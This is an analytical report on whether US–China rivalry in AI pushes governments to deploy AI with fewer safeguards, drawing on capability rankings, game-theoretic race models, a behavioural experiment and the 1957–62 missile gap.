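# The US–China race for advanced AI and its use in government and defence

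## The race and how to tell whether it makes deployment riskier

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. Since about 2022 politicians and company leaders, most of them American, have described the rivalry between the two as a race, and both governments are now moving AI into their armed forces and offices. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites an official example from 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In March 2026 US intelligence agencies judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030,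 The Cipher Brief reported.

A race, strictly speaking, is a competition in which each side's pace depends on its fear of the other's. Two countries can both move fast without racing, as would be the case if American firms would have released the same models in the same months without Chinese competition, and Chinese firms would have done the same without American competition. The distinction matters because the concern about racing is that fear of a rival causes a state to use AI before anyone has shown it to be safe.

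Both states have the money for such a contest. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put US military spending in 2024 at $997 billion and estimated China's at $314 billion. Neither total lists AI spending separately.

### Leading in models and leading in adoption

A country leads in frontier models if its developers have the most capable general-purpose systems, and in adoption if its companies, offices and armed forces do more real work with the systems they have. It can lead in one without leading in the other, since a country can invent a technology and use it badly.

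The United States leads in frontier models. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single capability score, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) notes that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked highest on the same score in November 2026.

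The size of the American lead is harder to establish, and estimates in 2026 varied widely. In April Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. That spring CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had seen at the time, was about eight months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, after a year in which it had averaged 10 to 15 percent, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead may have collapsed. Yet British and American government testers found the same model well below the frontier on cyber tasks, as reported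 in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

By 8 December, no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The article put the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, at 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January.

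Much of this disagreement comes from the units used to measure the gap. A percentage gap on a test shrinks as both models approach full marks, however far apart their abilities remain. Changing the test also changes the gap. Artificial Analysis had raised the weight of unpublished questions to 60 percent and that of complex agent tasks (long jobs that a model carries out by itself) to 55 percent, and the new mix exposed Chinese weaknesses in research and software engineering. That accounts for some of the jump from four points to 18, but probably not all of it, because Huxiu also reported that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little over a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. Four days earlier, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) had placed a different Chinese model 11 to 12 points behind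 on the same index, so even the current ranking is hard to establish.

The lead is better measured in months, which show how long it would last if the leader stood still. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, performed comparably to an American model from June on three simulated networks for hacking tests (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In July the institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months on such tasks for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it thinks the lag has broadly held. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, though Chinese developers have concentrated on them. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up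 to nine months. Four to nine months seems a fair estimate, and the American lead was probably wider in December than in July. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models outsiders cannot examine, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than these estimates suggest.

The evidence on adoption is less clear. The Stanford index ranked the United States 24th in the world, with an adoption rate of 28 percent against 61 percent in Singapore, but that figure covers the civilian economy and does not show whether China does better. The Chinese approach does suit wide use. Cut off from the best chips by US controls, Chinese firms have concentrated on dozens of open models with what DW described as "good enough" technology. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing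 group of dozens of Chinese ones. Price also helped for a while. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. By December, that advantage had mostly gone at the top of the market. A task cost $5.08 on GLM-5.4, from the Chinese firm Zhipu, and $1.01 on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which also scored 15 points higher.

The evidence on the armed forces is even patchier. US forces already use AI in intelligence and planning, largely through software from companies such as Palantir, but Perez thinks the harder problem is at the tactical level, with the units that do the fighting. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have to judge its forces from contracts, exercises and parades. The United States is ahead in observable combat use of AI, but comparisons across the rest of the two countries' forces are mostly guesswork.

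### How each government buys

The US government contracts with private laboratories for frontier AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first to put frontier models on classified government networks, and it signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. These companies own their models, sell much the same product to everyone and set the terms of use. They can therefore refuse a customer's request, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted it to waive limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The military also has to rely on products that companies design for offices. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security firm Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that war requires systems that can cope with deception, missing data and broken communications.

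Beijing relies on what it calls military-civil fusion. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, the state steers universities and laboratories towards military needs, lowers the contracting barriers that keep commercial firms out of defence work, and awards further contracts to scale up what proves useful. State-owned enterprises and defence institutes still form the core of the system, with a growing number of newer private vendors around them. A capability developed commercially, such as a language model, can reach a military unit through ordinary procurement.

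The difference between the two countries that matters for safety is that an American laboratory can object to its government's demands in public and go to court, while a Chinese one has much less room to do either. The Cipher Brief overstates both sides of the contrast when it says that China could set its technology sector to work for its military tomorrow, while the United States would first have to pass a bill. The Pentagon bought Claude without a new statute, and a government that can pressure a company still has to give soldiers a working product they trust.

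### The security dilemma

A state that feels unsafe arms itself. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the motive, so it arms as well. Each is trying to protect itself, but both end up in more danger, even if neither wants a war. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes the problem worse, partly because it is hard to count. A government can photograph another's missiles or aircraft but not the ability of a model, and the available tests are imprecise, as the 2026 dispute over percentages and months shows. A general who learns that the rival has fielded an AI system may be unable to tell whether it works, and know only that their own side lacks one. A hasty and even useless deployment in one country can therefore speed up deployment in the other.

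Another fear is that AI systems will take over much of the work of improving AI, and that one side might then quickly pull far ahead and reach superintelligence, a level far beyond human ability. States that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes gone to war to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that the US or China would do so, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war, and to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a likely place for a war to start.

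### Four views of the race

Some people argue that moving fast is safer because falling behind is the larger danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader can use part of its lead for extra safety work at the critical moment and can negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point about the talks with Beijing in May 2026, which he thought were possible only because the United States was ahead. The Pentagon applied the argument to the military in its January 2026 strategy memo, saying that moving too slowly now carries more risk than moving imperfectly.

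A lead reduces risk only if the leading country uses the time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would want a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. A six-month pause for safety work could also use up most or all of a four-to-nine-month lead. A country that skips checks to extend its lead takes on the risk before it can use the extra time to improve safety.

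Rendall and colleagues argue that the race itself is the danger. The United States might lose it, it might set off a war, or both countries might lose control of what they build. The third risk depends on the claim that AGI is quicker and easier to develop if the developer ignores safety. Racing then cuts the time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes rivals unwilling to share even the safety findings that would protect both. Where several actors disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide for everyone. Most of this concerns systems more capable than any that exists, and the paper relies more on argument than observation. But the pressure to neglect safety would apply just as well to drones and targeting programs, which already exist, so its effects there can be checked.

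They also acknowledge a weakness in their premise, since it is far from clear that the two countries are racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not, at least in public, behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

People who regard the race as largely a framing start from that doubt. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even where no race exists, by crowding out careful deliberation, and that it can start a real one. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri says the story serves as an argument against rules. He calls the resulting belief that a country must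 give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice", and supports his account with quotations from Vice President Vance, OpenAI and Google. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which did not become law. Its backers warned that without it the US would lose the race to China.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, tests three promises that the sacrifice depends on:

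- Deregulated speed buys a lasting lead. He replies that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
- Rules slow innovation. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though by his own account much of the research concerns environmental regulation, so how far it carries over to AI is uncertain.
- The trade improves national security on balance. He replies that weaker oversight makes disinformation, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely for everyone, the deregulating country included.

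Abiri's first reply holds up only in part. It measures the gap in percentages, which make the two countries look closest. Chinese models were never less than four months behind up to the end of 2025, and American models still held the top places a year later. Any single model's advantage expires quickly, as Abiri maintains, but new American models have so far renewed the country's lead. His point about interests is stronger. Companies gain freedom from oversight and politicians gain a simple story. That is a reason to distrust the claim when they make it, but it doesn't make the claim false, and Abiri accepts that AI poses real security problems.

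Another group thinks the focus on the frontier is misplaced because adoption will decide the outcome more than invention will. In their view, a lead of a few months in models means little on the battlefield because armed forces need years to absorb a technology. The Foreign Policy Research Institute sums up the premise of the Pentagon's strategy as "the side that learns and fields the fastest wins", and endorses most of it. Estes agrees that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys AI faster and connects it better to data and command systems.

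This view bears most directly on safeguards, because testing, security accreditation and review make up most of what a prototype must pass before it reaches a unit in the field. The institute welcomes a strategy that stops compliance requirements from holding up fielding. It also warns that forced data sharing gives attackers more targets, and that waivers without continuous evaluation let hidden problems accumulate, which could emerge when they would do the most harm. Estes lists auditability and human accountability among the things battlefield AI needs before anyone will rely on it. If he is right, some of what looks like delay is a necessary part of adoption, and a force that removes it may end up with systems its soldiers won't use.

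### Four questions for any case

Risky deployment means putting a system into real use with less testing, review or human oversight than it would otherwise have had. The definition does not depend on results, because a system can work perfectly without testing or kill the wrong people despite it. Speed alone does not make deployment risky either, so an office that adopts a chatbot in one month instead of twelve does not meet the definition if it still carries out all the usual checks.

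Four questions help to establish whether rivalry produced a risky deployment:

1. Did the people who made the decision give the rival as a reason?
2. Did the speed of deployment or a safeguard change?
3. Would the change have happened without the rival?
4. Did failure or harm follow?

Speeches and memos usually show whether officials cite competition with China as a reason for deploying AI. This is the weakest evidence that the race makes deployment riskier, because officials risk nothing by mentioning China and may get more funding if they do. Orders, deadlines and staff numbers show whether a safeguard changed. Evidence of harm is slow to appear, and armed forces classify their failures, so a lack of reported failures may only mean that they were kept secret.

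The hardest question is whether the change would have happened without the race, because other forces push in the same direction. One is commercial competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold all ten top places in the Artificial Analysis ranking and compete with one another for customers. They would surely keep releasing models quickly even if China had no AI industry, and a military that buys from them takes on some of that pace. Another force is war. Ukraine uses AI in autonomous drone operations and adapts it on the battlefield, but it is in a hurry because it is fighting Russia, and US–China competition explains little of that. Domestic politics can also weaken safeguards. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, including people who worked on AI safety. The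 drive to shrink the government is enough to explain that cut.

A decision to deploy can also have several causes, each sufficient on its own. For example, a military might order an AI system even without the rivalry with China, because the vendor wants the sale and the commander wants the tool. Asking only whether the order would have happened without the rivalry would then suggest that the rivalry played no part, which seems wrong. It is more useful to ask whether the order would have come as early, or with as few checks.

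If officials were already trying to remove a safeguard before they mentioned China, China was probably not the reason it was removed. It also helps to compare the US with countries that have no such rival, and to check whether a government's other actions fit its stated reason. A government that put staying ahead of China above everything else would be unlikely to sell it advanced chips, yet the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on those sales, including sales of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it has not consistently been racing.

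## What models and an experiment show about safety in a race

It is hard to establish whether the United States or China would have made a given deployment without the rivalry, because nobody can observe one country's choices with the other removed. Mathematical models offer a rough substitute, in which the modeller makes the rival weaker, friendlier or better informed and works out how much safety each side then chooses. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions, and some of the models below contradict each other, but together they suggest which features of a race should make it dangerous.

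### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later ones cite. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

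A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the laggard lets the leader win at safety s, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its payoff is then also just below s − Δ. Staying behind is at least as good for it as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses

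s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 and still win, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. At e = 0.5 it can maintain 0.4, and at e = 0.2 it can take every precaution. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6 at e = 0.5, the laggard would overtake it, because the laggard would get almost 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.3 by staying behind.

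The leader cuts its precautions here because of what the laggard might do, even though the laggard never gets ahead. The formula gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead leaves room for safety work, since a larger Δ always allows a higher s. But how much more safety a lead allows depends on how hostile the two sides are. The model also assumes that the leader wants to use its lead for safety, which Rendall and colleagues dispute in the case of the US government.

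The lead, Δ, has no natural unit outside the model. A lead of 0.2 is the head start a team would gain by dropping a fifth of all possible precautions, and nobody knows how to convert an American lead of four to nine months into a value of Δ. The formula is therefore useful for finding the direction of an effect, but not for forecasting.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous. Their model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters relative to skipping precautions. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum of 2, their formulas give a zero risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams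 are weak. A team that knows both capabilities takes risks whenever its rival's is close to its own, which happens more often. But when enmity and the maximum are both low, the race can be safer if each team knows both capabilities than if each knows only its own.

More teams usually mean more danger. In the same example, with all capabilities known, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent, because the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader.

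### Luck, and the size of the prize

In this model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its decisiveness parameter sets how strongly a performance lead raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the older formula, min(1, Δ/e). Where luck matters more, dropping a precaution does less to improve a state's chance of winning, and states generally keep more precautions.

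In simulations with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that, openness was safer, because a state that could see it was far behind had little reason to take risks.

They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller feared it might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in between, and that alone could explain much of the change.

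In these models, enmity measures how much a state loses if its rival gets there first, so it depends on the technology as well as on how much the two states dislike each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in a race for a new fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because second place is not much worse than first. Most military AI in use today seems closer to the fighter jet than to the atomic bomb, since a country that fields a targeting program six months late has not suffered a permanent loss. The models therefore predict strong pressure to cut corners on safety mainly where leaders believe that coming first settles the contest, as some do about superintelligence. Leaders who believe this about ordinary software will cut corners on that too, whether or not they are right.

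Safety is lower in two of their extensions. In one, the loser also tests or uses the technology, so its carelessness can cause a disaster too. This fits AI better than a race in which only the winner deploys anything, and it lowers safety on both sides because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In the other, some states mind a disaster less than others do. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that these are autocracies, and a democracy then chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. They base this assumption on research about military casualties, which is weak evidence for how China would treat AI.

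Models differ on whether a wider gap between rivals makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it always does. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a laggard avoids a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same work as showing that a wider gap makes the race riskier when hostility is high.

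### Races over many rounds

In a real race, each side has time to see what the other is doing and respond. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race of many rounds in which players copy whatever strategy works best. A player who ignores safety moves faster (1.5 times as fast in their main example) but risks a setback that wipes out its gains.

Two unsafe players share the prize 1.5 times as quickly as two safe ones, but keep it only if they avoid a setback. When the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent, they would do better if both were safe. But an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safe play spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, all players end up unsafe although they would all be better off safe. Adding more teams widens this range. Below 33 percent, the players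 are better off ignoring safety, at least if nobody outside the race gets hurt.

These thresholds apply when the final prize is near and outweighs anything the players earn on the way. When the prize is far off, the income from each round matters more than finishing first, and safe strategies usually win. Han and colleagues suggest that talk about how close the finish is could change how the race goes, though they did not model this effect. If it does, the race rhetoric that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about could do damage in this way.

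The case for secrecy may also be weaker when developers choose repeatedly. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they found hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. A firm can hardly reward a rival for holding back if it can't see that the rival has done so.

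### Two rivals or many

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concluded that two rivals are the worst case, contrary to Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the least restricted technology, so being more careful than the others makes a player less competitive without making it safer. In any stable outcome, all players are therefore equally reckless, and the player with the most reckless preferences determines how reckless they can be.

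His formula can be applied to players who would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk only in return for ten extra points of winning probability. If looser restrictions give a moderate advantage, two such players reach a catastrophe risk of 6.7 percent and five reach 4.5 percent. If the advantage is ten times as decisive, the risks are 42 and 32 percent. The risk is lower with more players because slightly loosening restrictions is less likely to decide the winner, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player. These are the best stable outcomes, but total recklessness by everyone is also always stable.

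A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper with a model that points the other way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among competing firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out just as hard, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. But a firm that can credibly commit to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too.

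I see no way to choose between these results for the US–China case on theory alone.

The race involves two states, at least three leading American firms and dozens of Chinese ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the United States and China as two identical players that learn to make AI safe at the same rate, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also be players. Even a race between two states doesn't have to end badly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives each country the option of a moratorium and argues that self-interest could lead them to choose it. The outcome in that model depends heavily on how large an advantage the winner gets, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

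### An experiment with 172 pairs

Models show what would be rational under their assumptions, but people often act differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simplified version of the repeated race. They recruited participants online and paired them at random, with each pair playing two companies competing for technological supremacy.

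In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 points against an opponent who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6 points respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 0.2 chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

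Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

Under these rules, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect far fewer points at the higher maximums than two who always choose Safe. Over nine rounds, the average length of a game, two Safe players can expect 59 points each. Two Unsafe players can expect 61 points each in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. Yet from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the other two.

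The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected more Safe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and they expected a participant's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and a simple comparison shows more Unsafe play in that group. But 69 percent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the group at 60 percent maximum risk. The difference in Unsafe play is not statistically significant in a regression that adjusts for nationality and other personal traits and allows for paired players' influence on each other.

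After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how play developed within each race, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. This analysis was exploratory, so it can suggest a pattern but is a weak test of one. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient in the fullest regression is 0.607, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 for a player whose own last choice was Safe. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient is only 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

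The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, being one step further behind raises the odds of Unsafe play by about a third if both players chose Safe in the previous round. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those ahead are estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the player's character, because players fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than their opponent.

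Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model of players who copy successful strategies, and it roughly reproduces the differences between the groups. They chose the model's four strategies after seeing the data, so the fit adds little independent support.

### From players to states

The experiment varied the risk but kept the competition constant, with every participant facing a rival, so it can't show how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe without one. That comparison matters most for the US–China case, and more data from the same design wouldn't provide it.

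The risk was also private, so a player who cut corners could lose their own winnings but could not hurt the opponent, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to everyone. Shared risk could well make players less careful. A player who bears the whole risk of their own choices has a good reason to be careful whatever the opponent does. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player sets the risk for everyone, so that reason disappears as soon as a rival is reckless. However, Han and colleagues found that sharing the risk among the players made no difference to their results for a short race.

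States could be more or less cautious than people playing for a few pounds in an experiment. A defence ministry has testers, lawyers and commanders who can slow a decision down, but it also has budgets and careers that depend on speeding one up. Simulated crises in which AI models play the leaders are even less like a real government.

Another difference is that participants saw after every round whether their opponent had been Safe or Unsafe, while governments rarely know that much about a rival's AI. If governments do copy each other's carelessness, they are often copying what they imagine the other side is doing. The experiment makes such copying plausible, but finding out whether it happens between governments requires looking at the record of what they did.

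### What experts expect

Many experts expect racing to cause harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several anonymous rounds and can revise its answers after reading other members' reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks between them. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts who rated it put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6 percent if governments and companies carried on as usual, and at 7 percent if they took pragmatic precautions.

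These figures are expert judgements, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The bar for a catastrophe was also lower than the word suggests, since either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted. The category covers rivalry between companies and between countries, so the 16.6 percent is not an estimate for the US–China race. The panel is also not fully independent of the theories above, because Han and Ó hÉigeartaigh are both among the study's authors, many of whom served as panellists.

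The fall from 16.6 to 7 percent was one of the largest for any risk. This may mean the experts think racing is easier to restrain than most dangers from AI, but the study left "pragmatic" precautions largely undefined, and a risk with a high initial estimate has more room to fall.

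## The missile race of 1957 to 1962

Governments keep most of their military AI work secret, but much of the record of the missile race is now public. Between 1957 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union competed to build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Many American leaders feared that their country was falling far behind, and the Air Force put its first ICBM, the Atlas, on alert while still testing it.

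### A gap that did not exist

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, US intelligence agencies judged in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviet programme might already be running on a "crash" basis. They expected the first ten missiles to be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, a hundred about a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten. The expected Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap".

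These forecasts rested on very little evidence. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in February 1959 of mass-producing ICBMs, and that the CIA accepted the boast as fact in a June paper. In August a panel of outside experts noticed that the Soviets had flown only 15 tests since the previous November, rather than the 20 to 30 it had expected, and concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. The agencies then dropped the idea that the Soviets were running a crash programme, but their next forecast, approved in February 1960, was still far too high. The table compares it with the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviets had.

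| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main mistake was to assume the Soviets would deploy the R-7, the missile they kept testing, in large numbers. It flew well, but its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long and it needed enormous support facilities. The Soviets built only a few and continued work on a smaller successor.

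Some analysts noticed that evidence was missing. They estimated from American experience that a Soviet force of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Gaps in the coverage of the U-2 spy plane could explain why nobody had found the launch sites, but not why there was no other sign of so much work. The Air Force replied that the agencies were failing to collect the evidence. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made more accurate estimates of the ICBM programme, so American assumptions probably contributed to the error as much as Soviet secrecy did.

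Institutional interests also affected the estimates. In the August 1960 estimate, the Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy predicted 200. The estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter think served the short-term interests of the services. Both men worked for the CIA, which was also a party to the dispute, and its preferred figure of 400 was more than four times too high.

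Better information ended the argument. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over Soviet territory stopped. But usable satellite photographs began to arrive in August, and in spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. The September 1961 estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Even that was probably somewhat high, since the Soviets had four in the middle of the year. Its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 was right. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

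According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the years of the supposed missile gap.

### Atlas on alert before the tests were over

The Air Force traditionally tested a prototype thoroughly before starting production. In the early 1950s, its staff expected that under this approach they would not be testing Atlas prototypes until 1963 (Spires, *Assured Access*, 2021). General Bernard Schriever, who ran the missile programme from 1954, replaced this sequence with "concurrency", in which his organisation designed, tested and manufactured the missile, built its bases and trained its crews at the same time.

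According to *SAC Missile Chronology 1939-1988*, the Strategic Air Command, which operated US nuclear bombers and missiles, accepted its first Atlas launcher in October 1958, before the version meant for it, the Atlas D, had flown. In spring 1959 three Atlas Ds in a row exploded within three minutes of launch, according to the National Park Service's *Atlas ICBM*. The first successful launch was on 28 July. Six weeks later the head of Strategic Air Command declared the missile operational, and on 31 October one went on alert with a nuclear warhead. Test flights of the same version from Cape Canaveral continued until January 1961. Of the 49 launches in that series, 35 succeeded completely, eight succeeded in part and six failed.

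Atlas therefore fits the definition of risky deployment, since it entered service with much less testing than the Air Force's usual procedure required. Concurrency postponed much of the testing until the missile was already in the field, so any fault engineers found then was also present in deployed weapons.

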